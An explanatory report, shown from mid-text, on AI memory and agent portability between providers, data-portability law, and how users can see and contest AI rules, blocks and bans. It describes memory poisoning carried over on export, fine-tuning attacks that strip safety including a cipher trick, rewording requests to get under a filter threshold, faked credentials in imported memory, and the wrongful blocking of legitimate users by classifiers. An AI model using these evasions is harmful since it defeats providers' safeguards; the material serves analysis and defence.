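Qwen's accuracy fell 13 percentage points when it used Llama's notes, while Llama's rose 10 points with Qwen's. The two effects nearly cancel, and the planned test of the average found no general penalty for switching. Accuracy depended on which model had written the notes. About 80% of the shortfall in accuracy with notes arose because the model writing them left out or garbled facts. Someone who moves to a better assistant may therefore still have to rely on the worse assistant's notes.

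The switch barely affected fixed-format records, such as "project A – deadline – Friday". But Goyal and Ray designed the format around the facts they were going to ask about, and the facts of a real user's life don't fit a fixed format as neatly.

The full transcript also gave much better accuracy than notes, at 71% for Llama and 91% for Qwen. Given the original history, Qwen could rebuild its notes to at least 90% of their normal usefulness in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never succeeded because it ran out of room before finishing. Neither model could do this from the inherited notes alone. Users are therefore better off exporting and keeping both their conversations and the memory summary.

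Many memory systems also store each passage as a vector, a list of numbers used for searching. In one study, mixing vectors from two versions of the same search model gave less than half the improvement of rebuilding the whole index. An export should therefore contain the text, so the new provider can make its own vectors.

These percentages come from small models and artificial histories, so they are not reliable estimates for ChatGPT or Gemini. *MIGRO* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. Its memory system was designed to be portable, and after moving from one small Qwen model to models from other families, it still beat keyword search and a window of recent messages on every model tested.

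Two models may also interpret the same note differently. "The deadline was moved, but only if the client signs off" leaves open whether the client has signed. *Memory Canonicalization* (Vadnere and Lonarkar, 2026) tested whether rewriting such notes to remove the ambiguity before storing them improved agreement between models, using 176 artificial memories and three model families. The rewriting didn't significantly improve agreement about facts, and a small improvement in agreement about emotional tone was no longer significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

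### Moving an agent in the middle of a task

An agent's unfinished work is harder to move than a list of preferences. Earendil's *The Session You Cannot Take With You* (2026) proposes a test in which the user exports the session, revokes the old provider's credentials, and asks another provider's model to continue from the exported file. The new model must have enough readable information to carry on, but it need not produce the same words as the old one.

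Earendil, a software company that builds tools on these models, divides this into five checks. Users should be able to see what the model saw and did, export a self-contained record, let other software reconstruct the context, work out afterwards why the agent acted as it did, and find and delete every copy on the provider's servers.

Suppose the treasurer of a village hall uploads the hall's accounts and asks an agent to find a grant for a new roof. The agent reads 40 web pages, rules out 11 of 14 grants and starts drafting an application for the best one left. When the draft is half finished, she moves to another provider. Her messages and the draft go with her, but three other things may not.

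- **The agent's reasoning.** OpenAI and Anthropic return a model's full reasoning to outside software only in encrypted form, sometimes with a readable summary. The new model can see that the agent rejected 11 grants but perhaps not why, so it may waste time reconsidering them or wrongly revive one.
- **The search results.** When the provider runs the web search, the user gets citations and perhaps a list of addresses, without the full text that the model read. If two pages gave different deadlines and the agent chose one, the new model has to find the pages again, and they may have changed.
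- **Anything stored under an identifier.** The exported record may refer to the accounts, or even to the whole earlier conversation, by a code that works only on the old provider's servers. Once the treasurer revokes her credentials, the code is useless.

How badly this affects her depends on the application she uses. OpenAI's programming interface stores responses on OpenAI's servers by default, but a developer can turn that off and save the full messages locally. A developer can also run searches in its own software and keep the passages they return.

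The treasurer could ask the old agent for a handover note before she leaves, listing each grant, the reason for rejecting it and the relevant quotations. That would help a great deal, though the note would be another summary written by a model.

In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model benefits from its predecessor's reasoning. Their agents did linked series of shopping, travel-planning and research tasks, and the researchers changed the model partway through each series. A small Qwen model that took over from a larger one completed 28.6% of the remaining tasks when it had the complete history, 12.5% without the larger model's reasoning, and 14.7% with summaries.

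When the larger model took over from the small one, it completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks with the full history and 29.9% with summaries. With the full history, it copied some of the weaker model's behavior, such as checking its work less often.

If the same holds for commercial models, withholding reasoning would most harm people who move from a strong model to a weaker one, including those who leave a leading hosted service for an open-weight model they can run themselves. However, the experiment switched models only between tasks and used models whose reasoning the researchers could read.

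A model's reasoning can get lost when only the software around it changes. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, left out OpenAI's models running in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Claude models running in OpenAI's Codex, because neither combination preserved reasoning between steps. A program that stored the missing data and put it back could repair the Codex combination. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a translation layer that discarded GPT-5.1's reasoning without reporting an error. The agent still finished its job and passed the accuracy check, so an ordinary user would have had no sign of the loss.

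### Why providers withhold these records

Providers hide reasoning mainly to stop competitors from copying their models. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) describes how exposed reasoning could enable large-scale distillation. Copying is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards.

Encryption can also protect privacy, because the provider can hand the encrypted reasoning to the customer's software and decrypt it briefly for the next request, without keeping a copy. Earendil accepts this benefit but points out that the encryption hides the reasoning from the user, not from the provider. Storing a conversation on the provider's servers also reduces the data the application has to send with each request.

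Providers have a good reason to withhold a model's raw reasoning, because competitors could use it for distillation. That risk is a weak reason to withhold the web pages the model consulted, and it doesn't justify making customers' own files hard to retrieve. Earendil wants providers to offer a full export of hosted searches, including the queries, passages and times. A provider could do that, and add a short readable explanation of each decision, without releasing the raw reasoning.

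### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to data portability. They can obtain the personal data they "provided" to a company in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, and pass it to another company. Where technically feasible, they can have the first company send it directly. The right applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract, and exercising the right must not harm other people's rights.

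The word "provided" limits the right. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017, it includes data a company observes, such as a record of activity, but not data the company infers. The right therefore covers a user's messages, files, instructions and any memory she dictated. It probably doesn't cover the system's guess that she is looking for a new job. She can still ask to see that guess under Article 15, the right of access, but the company doesn't have to supply it in a form that another assistant could use.

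Article 20 of the GDPR also does not require the new provider to accept the data. Europeans have had the right to take their data out since 2018, but Google launched its import tools everywhere except Europe.

Two newer EU laws go further for some services. The Data Act requires cloud companies to let customers switch provider on no more than two months' notice and, from January 2027, bans switching charges. This should help businesses that buy AI as a cloud service, though it is less clear whether the Act covers an ordinary chatbot subscription. The Digital Markets Act requires "gatekeepers", the largest platforms, to give users free, continuous and real-time access to their data. It can cover virtual assistants, but it binds a company only for the services the European Commission has designated.

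The United States has no general federal right for users to take their personal context to another provider. The ACCESS Act would require large platforms to build interfaces for outside agents. A user's agent could use these interfaces to examine the personal data a platform holds and potentially remove it, according to *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights* (Boulos, 2025). The bill was first drafted after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained millions of Facebook users' data without authorisation. Senator Mark Warner, who later introduced the AI AGENT Act, has reintroduced it with support from both parties. Boulos wants a broader right of access to data and systems, for users and for the software they choose. He works for Imbue, which makes tools for AI agents and would benefit from such a right.

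California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information, so residents can ask to see the inferences a company has made about them. But the law requires a portable format only for information obtained from the consumer. Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025, gives users a right to move their data, but it was written for social networks, not chatbots.

### The Data Transfer Initiative's principles

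The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that develops tools for moving data between services, has proposed rules specifically for AI. Riley (2025), in *We Need to Control Personal AI Data*, sets out five principles:

1. Users should be able to download their personal data in a structured, documented format, and to have one AI service send it directly to another.
2. Portability should cover personal data, including data used to customise the service, but not training data, model weights or other parts of the service unrelated to the individual user.
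3. The tools should follow an open technical standard, and services that receive data this way should also let it leave.
4. AI services should communicate through open protocols, without unduly restrictive terms.
5. Companies that transfer data directly should check each other's security and privacy practices and verify the identity of users.

The initiative's definition of personal data is broader than Article 20's. It includes the assistant's replies, records of the user's activity, and information from other sources that the service uses to personalise its answers. It leaves out data that the company has combined with other users' data.

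The Data Transfer Initiative's *The future of AI hinges on data portability and APIs* (2025) supports a kind of openness that excludes model weights, which avoids the main argument over open models. It says this approach preserves companies' investment in their own technology. The approach also leaves intact the safeguards that depend on keeping the weights private. However, a user who takes her history to a new model can't take the model she liked, and the initiative acknowledges that the same data may produce different behaviour elsewhere.

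It is unclear whether the exclusion applies if a provider personalises a model by training a small set of extra weights on one user's data. Those weights relate specifically to her, so the second principle might cover them, but they would be useless without the model they were made for. The provider could instead give her the training examples, which would be more useful.

The principles are voluntary. Riley (2025), in *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data*, says that chatbots customarily let people download their conversations, but worries that companies will become less willing to allow this as personal data grows more valuable to them. Google's import tools show the opposite incentive, since a company trying to win a rival's customers gains from making it easy to switch, though the market leader has less reason to help.

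### Keeping the data and inviting the services in

Moving data from one company to another usually leaves a copy with both. Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues argue in *Data Portability Revisited* (2025) that existing portability laws still favour the companies that hold the data. They would rather people gathered their data in a secure space they control and let services access it there. Paulius Jurcys, a co-author, co-founded Prifina, a personal data company.

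Part of the necessary technology exists. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data sources, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all support it. A user could keep her notes and preferences on her own server, connect Claude to it, and later switch to Gemini without waiting for an export. However, MCP only carries the data. As Vadnere and Lonarkar point out, it doesn't specify what a memory should contain or how a model should interpret it.

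Sending an export also gives up less privacy than the user might think, because keeping the original herself doesn't keep the data private. When the assistant reads a note to answer a question, the note reaches the provider's computers and may stay there. OpenAI says that disconnecting an app prevents future access but doesn't delete conversations that already used its contents. Keeping the original does give the user a master copy that no company can withhold from her, and some choice over what each assistant can see.

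She also has to protect it. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that the company doesn't control, monitor or secure MCP servers that users add themselves. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) similarly notes that moving a whole agent can give users more control but may put the agent somewhere less secure. Most people would probably need a company to run the server for them, and would then depend on that company.

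### Other people's secrets, stolen files and planted instructions

Personal context usually includes information about other people. Sanglaji mentions a sibling's name as something Gemini could learn from an import, and a user's chat history may also contain a friend's illness or a colleague's divorce. Those people never agreed to let either company hold the information. Google uses imported memories and chats to improve its services, including by training AI models, and human reviewers see some chats. It asks users to upload only content they have the right to share, but few people will read through three years of conversations to check.

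A good import tool would let the user leave out particular people or subjects before anything is sent. Anthropic suggests editing its prompt to exclude sensitive information, which works for a summary but not for a ZIP file of complete chats. Google notes that downloading data doesn't remove it, so the user should also delete her data from the old service. On ChatGPT, she would have to delete saved memories separately from the chats they came from.

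An export also puts everything in one file that a thief could steal. Providers have made the download harder to steal. ChatGPT's link expires after 24 hours and works only for someone signed in to the account that requested it. Claude's link has similar limits and may work only once. Google schedules the archive for two days later for people enrolled in its Advanced Protection Program, which gives the owner some time to notice a request they didn't make. These measures don't protect the file once it is stored unencrypted on a laptop. Direct transfer between companies would avoid that problem, but an impostor could request a transfer to their own account, or a dishonest company could pose as a legitimate service. The Data Transfer Initiative's fifth principle addresses both risks.

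Imported memories can also carry an attack. An assistant may read its memories at the start of many conversations, so a malicious instruction among them can keep working for months. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. A user who exports such a memory may transfer the attack to another provider.

If the new assistant never treated imported text as instructions, it would be safer but would ignore legitimate preferences such as "always answer in French". A provider could instead accept harmless preferences and ask the user to confirm anything that would send data out, spend money or change a security setting. Claude already lets users review the entries after an import. Recording where each memory came from would also help. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* describes a proposed format, Portable Agent Memory, that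 does this and limits what each agent can access. The record can show that a memory came from an unfamiliar web page, but a memory from a familiar source may still be unsafe.

### Which safeguards follow the user

All seven developer-side safeguards remain in place after a transfer because no weights move. The new provider's refusals and classifiers apply to every request, whatever the imported history contains. If a user imports a fake conversation in which another assistant helped write ransomware, the new provider can still block the user's next request for ransomware.

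However, the new provider should not rely on claims about the user's identity in an imported memory, because anyone can add "I am an approved penetration tester" before importing it. The provider has to do its own checks before giving access to a less restricted model such as Mythos 5. Genuine testers must therefore apply again each time they switch, unless providers agree on a credential that they can all verify.

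Switching providers weakens monitoring across sessions most. The old provider may have noticed a pattern of suspicious requests over several months or suspended the account, but the exports contain no obvious record of either. A user can also delete incriminating conversations before uploading the rest. The new provider then sees a harmless history and starts monitoring from scratch.

Portability is only a small part of that problem, since a suspended user can already open an account elsewhere without transferring any history. Providers could share records of serious misuse, but one company's mistake might shut an innocent person out of every leading model. Providers would need to limit any such scheme to grave cases, tell people when they are listed, and let them appeal.

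## Can users see and contest the rules an AI follows?

A user who switches providers becomes subject to another company's rules. Unlike someone running open weights, she can't ignore them, so her control depends on being able to read the rules, change some of them and challenge mistakes.

### Four sets of rules

Suppose a nurse asks the AI assistant in a pharmacy chain's app how much of a common painkiller would be fatal. She wants to know when to send a patient to hospital, but the assistant won't answer. Any of four sets of rules could have caused the refusal.

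| Rules | What they control | Who writes them | Can the nurse read them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | What people may do with the model | The developer | Yes |
| Behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution | How the model should respond | The developer | Yes |
| Deployer's instructions | How the model behaves in one product | The pharmacy chain | Usually not |
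| Classifier thresholds | How suspicious a request must look before a filter blocks it | The developer | No |

The usage policy is part of the contract, and a user who breaks it can lose her account. The behaviour document only describes what the developer is trying to train the model to do.

A deployer instructs an AI through a system prompt, which the deployer's software adds before the conversation starts. The legal website Lawfare points out that Anthropic publishes the system prompts it writes for Claude, while other AI labs keep theirs private, and that these prompts can change quickly.

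Thresholds are the hardest rules for users to see. A classifier might score each request from 0 to 1 and block everything above 0.8. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.6, the classifier will block more requests even though the published policy hasn't changed. A developer may also block requests that its policy permits, as Anthropic does with Fable 5's safety margin. Reading the policy won't always tell users what they can do.

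### Who can change a default?

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, business customers direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

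The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The previous edition (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest account of the hierarchy's five levels. OpenAI uses "developer" for a customer who builds on its models, usually a deployer.

- Root rules come only from OpenAI, and nobody else can override them. Most are prohibitions, for example on helping to create biological weapons.
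- System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age.
- Developer instructions come from the deployer, who can also change the Spec's developer-level defaults.
- User instructions come from the person in the conversation. She can change user-level defaults by saying so, unless a higher rule prevents it.
- Guidelines give way to context alone. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate doesn't also have to ask it to swear.

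OpenAI's October 2026 revision moved a few rules between these levels. OpenAI lowered one of them from root to user level, so users can now explicitly relax the requirement that a model control and communicate the side effects of its actions. The company also removed most of its detailed style guidance, leaving the model to adapt to what people prefer. Users can ask for a one-sided argument, but the model should not give one just because it guesses they would like it.

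A new passage on context in OpenAI's Model Spec covers saved memories. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article from a German site for IT professionals, explains that a preference the model has inferred must never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. The model should also answer fully and correctly when asked how it used someone's context. KIberblick suggests testing this by asking the model why it personalised an answer. The test is worth trying but proves little, because a model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match what influenced its answer.

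Anthropic takes a different approach in its constitution, which it published in January 2026 to replace a list of principles from 2023. The new constitution explains the company's reasoning at length and relies more on Claude's judgment. Fortune reported that it also has a few hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Deployers, which Anthropic calls "operators", can adjust Claude's defaults within limits Anthropic sets, and users can adjust them further within limits the operator sets.

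Some defaults protect users from the operator. Claude should tell people what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It should also give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk, and should not deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. If the pharmacy's assistant ran on Claude, the chain could restrict it to questions about opening hours, but it should still tell the nurse that she needs to ask someone else.

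| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Who may change a default | Deployers and users, depending on its level | Operators within Anthropic's limits, and users within the operator's |
| What no user can change | Root and system rules, and the deployer's valid restrictions | Hard constraints, Anthropic's other limits, and the operator's valid restrictions |
| How the company announces changes | Dated editions, a public changelog and a blog post | New editions on its website |
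| How far models comply | OpenAI admits that they do not yet fully reflect the Spec | Anthropic promises to report departures, for example in the technical reports it publishes with its models |

OpenAI's method makes changes easier to find, because anyone can compare two editions. OpenAI also announces changes to the models themselves in dated release notes, but these can be vague. In one note from February 2026, OpenAI promised responses "more measured and grounded in tone", which wouldn't help a user find out why a particular request had started to fail.

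Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and Anthropic aims to keep its other guidance consistent with it. But Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the constitution does not settle who must approve an amendment. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, considers the constitution a meaningful contribution to transparency. He credits Anthropic with disclosing even the awkward point that its own interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users.

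Both companies let users adjust the model's behaviour within limits the companies control. Users can find out that a limit has changed, but they have no vote on the change.

### Settings and hosted fine-tuning

The simplest way to change a hosted model's behaviour is through its settings. A user can choose a personality, turn memory off or write standing instructions such as "always give metric units". The provider's software adds these choices to the model's input without changing the weights. The instructions have only a user's authority. Writing "I am a nurse, so answer all medical questions" may change how the model interprets an ambiguous request, but it doesn't switch off a classifier.

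Hosted fine-tuning changes the model more deeply. The customer uploads example prompts with good answers, and the developer trains a private version on them and runs it on its own servers. A hospital could use this to teach a model its format for discharge letters. The customer can use the new version but never receives its weights.

Attackers can also use fine-tuning to weaken a model's refusals. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*). Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the model's refusals, though less.

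A developer can screen the uploaded examples, but Halawi, Wei and colleagues showed in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024) how to get past that check. They taught GPT-4 a cipher using data that looked harmless, then trained it on harmful requests and answers written in the cipher. The model then followed harmful instructions in the cipher 99% of the time, and ordinary filters couldn't read the requests or the answers.

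These experiments used older models, and developers have had time to improve their defences, but the results still show that keeping the weights private isn't enough to make fine-tuning safe. The developer also has to test each new version, monitor its use and be ready to delete it, all of which it can do with a hosted model. A sensible compromise would be to offer settings to everyone and deeper fine-tuning to customers the developer has checked, while still running the classifiers outside the model.

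### Why most blocks can be wrong

A classifier can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it blocks someone. The following figures are hypothetical and illustrate how this can happen.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 requests are malicious. The classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- malicious requests blocked: 99% of 100 = 99
- benign requests blocked: 1% of 999,900 = 9,999
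- share of blocks that are correct: 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

About 99 of every 100 people the classifier blocks have done nothing wrong. Malicious requests are so rare that even a small error rate on legitimate requests produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones. If the developer cut that error rate to 0.1%, the classifier would wrongly block about 1,000 requests, and 9% of its blocks would be correct. Catching the one malicious request in 100 that it misses would hardly change the result.

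Blocking 9,999 harmless requests might be worthwhile if the other 99 blocked requests could help someone cause mass casualties, but it would be hard to defend if those 99 were merely rude. In either case, a block is very weak evidence against the user, and a developer that suspended accounts after a single block would mostly suspend innocent people. Several blocks are better evidence unless they share a cause. For example, a toxicologist's work may trigger the same filter every day.

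Appeals let such people correct the record and help the developer find its mistakes. If hundreds of nurses appeal over the same kind of question, the classifier probably needs retraining.

People can't review every block. If 5% of wrongly blocked users appealed and each case took ten minutes, reviewers would need about 83 hours for every million requests. At a billion requests a day, they would need over 83,000 hours a day. Human review is realistic for suspended accounts and for repeated blocks that stop someone from working. For an isolated block, a provider may be able to offer only a quick automated second check and a button for reporting mistakes.

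### From notice to outside appeal

A user who wants to contest a decision needs notice of it, reasons for it, review by a person, a deadline, restoration of what they lost, and an appeal to someone outside the company. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online intermediaries, gives users of social networks and marketplaces most of these, while AI services offer their users less.

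| Step | Claude and ChatGPT | What the DSA requires of online platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The user sees a refusal, and Fable 5 announces when a weaker model answers; the company notifies users of suspensions | Notice by the time the restriction takes effect |
| Reasons | Often only the general policy area | The facts, the rule, and whether automation played a part |
| Human review | An appeal form for suspended accounts; a feedback button for single answers | Qualified staff must supervise appeals, and software alone may not decide them |
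| Deadline | No general deadline | A "timely" decision by the platform; normally 90 days for an outside body |
| Restoration | The account returns if the appeal succeeds | The platform must reverse a mistaken decision without undue delay |
| Outside appeal | The courts, or arbitration for most US users of ChatGPT | An independent dispute body, whose decision is not binding, or the courts |

Users aren't always told when they are switched to a different model. In September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that OpenAI was moving some emotional conversations from the model they had chosen to another one. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users who didn't suspect a switch had no reason to ask. Fable 5's automatic message is much better, because users can't contest a downgrade they don't know about.

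The professional access programmes for less restricted models partly substitute for appeals. They let a penetration tester establish her credentials once, before she is blocked, instead of arguing about each request. They don't help someone whose application the developer wrongly rejects unless she can contest that decision too.

### Does the Digital Services Act cover chatbots?

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA). The deadline for compliance is the end of November (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). ChatGPT's search function had about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, above the designation threshold of 45 million (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine"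 In The EU*).

The designation adds less to users' rights than it might seem. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the duties that now apply to the search function: risk assessment, mitigation, independent audits, data access, and transparency reports. None of these gives the nurse a right to have someone reconsider her question.

The DSA's individual remedies depend on the type of service:

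- Article 14 applies to all intermediaries. They must explain in their terms how they restrict what users provide, including through algorithms and human review, and must enforce the terms diligently, objectively and proportionately.
- Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information for their users. They must give reasons when they remove a user's content or suspend her account because of it.
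- Articles 20 and 21 provide the internal appeal and the outside dispute body. They apply only to online platforms, which store users' content and also spread it to the public.

ChatGPT stores conversations, so it is reasonable to argue that it is a hosting service and that Article 17 covers some suspensions. Articles 20 and 21 probably don't apply to private conversations, because these aren't spread to the public. Even Article 17 fits refusals poorly, because the company is declining to produce something new rather than removing something the user provided.

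The audits could still help users as a group. A very large search engine has to assess risks to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, and an auditor could ask how often its filters block lawful questions. That would pressure OpenAI to fix a bad classifier, but it wouldn't help any particular person the classifier had blocked. To give individuals a remedy, EU legislators would have to explicitly extend the appeal rights to AI services.

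European privacy law may help users contest some decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such decisions are allowed, it generally gives people a right to human intervention. Losing an account that a business depends on might qualify, but a single refused answer almost certainly would not.

### What the figures on bans reveal

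Anthropic publishes figures on bans and appeals in its Transparency Hub. For the second half of 2025 it reported about 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals. So about 3.6% of bans led to an appeal, and about 3.3% of appeals succeeded.

The low success rate might mean that Anthropic rarely bans the wrong person or that its reviewers rarely change their minds, so it doesn't show that the other bans were correct. The low appeal rate also isn't evidence that most users accepted the decision. Fraudsters who open accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal, and some innocent users give up or never find the form.

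Developers could make these figures much more informative by having outsiders recheck a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed. They could also report how long appeals take and break the results down by type of violation. The totals leave out individual blocked requests, where the arithmetic above suggests most mistakes occur.

### How much should a developer explain?

Detailed reasons for a refusal help both honest users and attackers. Suppose the nurse learns that a filter scored her question at 0.83 and blocks anything above 0.80. She can now add context about her patient. But a poisoner given the same details can reword his question until it scores below 0.80 and get his answer. An explanation that names the suspicious phrase would help him do this faster.

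Hiding every decision isn't a good solution, because it does the most harm to people who aren't testing the system. An attacker already learns from a refusal that the request failed, and a persistent one can often detect a silent downgrade from the quality of the answers.

A developer can give users less detail than reviewers. The user should learn that a filter acted, which published rule it was enforcing, whether her account is at risk and how to appeal. She doesn't need the score, the threshold or the words that triggered the filter. A human reviewer and an outside reviewer bound by confidentiality should see all of these. Limits on repeated appeals would stop attackers from using them to test variations.

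Monitoring across accounts requires more secrecy. If a developer told a suspended fraudster that it had linked his 200 accounts through a shared payment card, he would use different cards next time. The developer could instead tell him that it suspended the accounts for coordinated fraud, and let a reviewer check the evidence.

### The Pentagon contests a usage policy

The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, made the most prominent challenge to a usage policy in 2026. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the appeals court's opinion.

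In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The dispute ended a $200 million contract, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*.

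The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law should determine how the military operates, and that a private supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful missions. It also doesn't want to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, such as a battle, when a commander can't stop to discuss the usage policy. Eastman (2026) treats this second argument as central in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*.

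Anthropic argues that requiring uses to be lawful is too weak a limit, because current models are too unreliable to control weapons without human supervision and AI could make mass surveillance possible on a scale lawmakers never anticipated. It also argues that a customer who dislikes its terms can buy from someone else, and that the government went much further by punishing the company for refusing.

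The courts have disagreed about that punishment. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude but blocked the wider measures against the company. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling on a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement law, sided with the Pentagon two to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk.

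On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

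A government shouldn't have to buy a tool that its supplier won't let it use as it wishes. That is a reason to buy a different tool, but it doesn't justify penalties that reach beyond the contract.

The Pentagon could negotiate with Anthropic's chief executive, cancel a large contract and use powers that no ordinary customer has, but it still failed to change the two clauses. An individual who objects to a usage policy can write to the company or leave. That imbalance is a reason to give ordinary users a formal appeals process, but also to be careful about what the process can change. If a customer's appeal could rewrite the policy, the most powerful customers would use it most. Appeals should decide whether the developer applied its rules correctly, and changes to the rules need a separate, public procedure.

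### Would an outside board help?

Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt by a technology company to have outsiders review its decisions. It has heard appeals about Facebook and Instagram posts since 2020. Meta funds the board through a trust, so that the company can't simply stop paying members who rule against it. Meta must follow the board's decision on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. It must respond publicly to the board's policy recommendations, but it can reject them.

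Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021. Meta's Oversight Board upheld the suspension but objected that the company's rules contained no indefinite penalty. It gave Meta six months to choose a proportionate penalty, and Meta set a two-year suspension with conditions for his return. AI users could benefit from the same principle, that a company shouldn't impose a penalty its rules don't contain.

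The board's main weakness is its limited capacity. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and issued just over 50 decisions. It overturned Meta's original decision in around 90% of those decisions, but this rate is a poor measure of Meta's overall accuracy because the board picks difficult and important cases. Meta also decides when to consult the board. In January 2025 the company announced major changes to its moderation rules, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily.

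A similar board for AI could not review thousands of blocked requests an hour, but it could take a few representative cases, such as that of a toxicologist whom a biology filter keeps blocking, and order the developer to reconsider its decisions about everyone in the same position. It would need confidential access to prompts and classifier scores, which are more sensitive than public Facebook posts. For ordinary suspensions, the DSA's certified dispute bodies are a better model, because they are supposed to decide each eligible case. Their decisions aren't binding, though, so a developer could ignore them.

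### Can the public help write the rules?

An appeal challenges how a company applies its rules, but users may object to the rules themselves. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting members of the public draft the rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

About 1,000 American adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept statements that won support across opinion groups, combined similar ones and turned the result into a constitution. They then trained one small model on it and another on Anthropic's constitution from that time.

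The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described behaviour to encourage rather than behaviour to avoid. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that a developer can use public input in training without making the model less capable, but it is weaker evidence of public control. Anthropic ran it once, with Americans only, and its staff made many choices in turning votes into training material. Keeping only statements with broad support also left out the disputes that most need a fair procedure. The company had no obligation to use the result in its products.

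OpenAI has also collected public feedback. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* mentions a pilot study with more than 1,000 users of an earlier Spec. In both cases the company chose the questions and kept the final decision. A stronger process would require the company to publish the public's proposals and explain in writing why it rejected any. The company could keep its hard constraints out of the vote, since a majority of users shouldn't be able to authorise help with a bioweapon.

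### Which disclosures keep the safeguards intact?

None of these arrangements requires the developer to release the weights, so it can keep all seven safeguards. The only risk is disclosing too much about how the safeguards work.

| Information | Who should see it | Effect on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy, behaviour document and a log of changes | Everyone | Little risk, because it describes limits without explaining how to evade them |
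| Deployer's instructions | Everyone, apart from security details and trade secrets | Usually little risk, provided that safety doesn't depend on keeping the prompt secret |
| Notice of a block or downgrade, with the rule applied | The affected user | Gives attackers some feedback, which limits on repeated attempts can reduce |
| Error rates, bans, appeals and reversals | Everyone, as totals | Little risk if the categories are broad |
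| Thresholds, scores and trigger phrases | Reviewers and auditors, in confidence | Publishing them would make classifiers easier to evade |
| Signals that link accounts | Reviewers and auditors, in confidence | Publishing them would weaken monitoring and suspensions |

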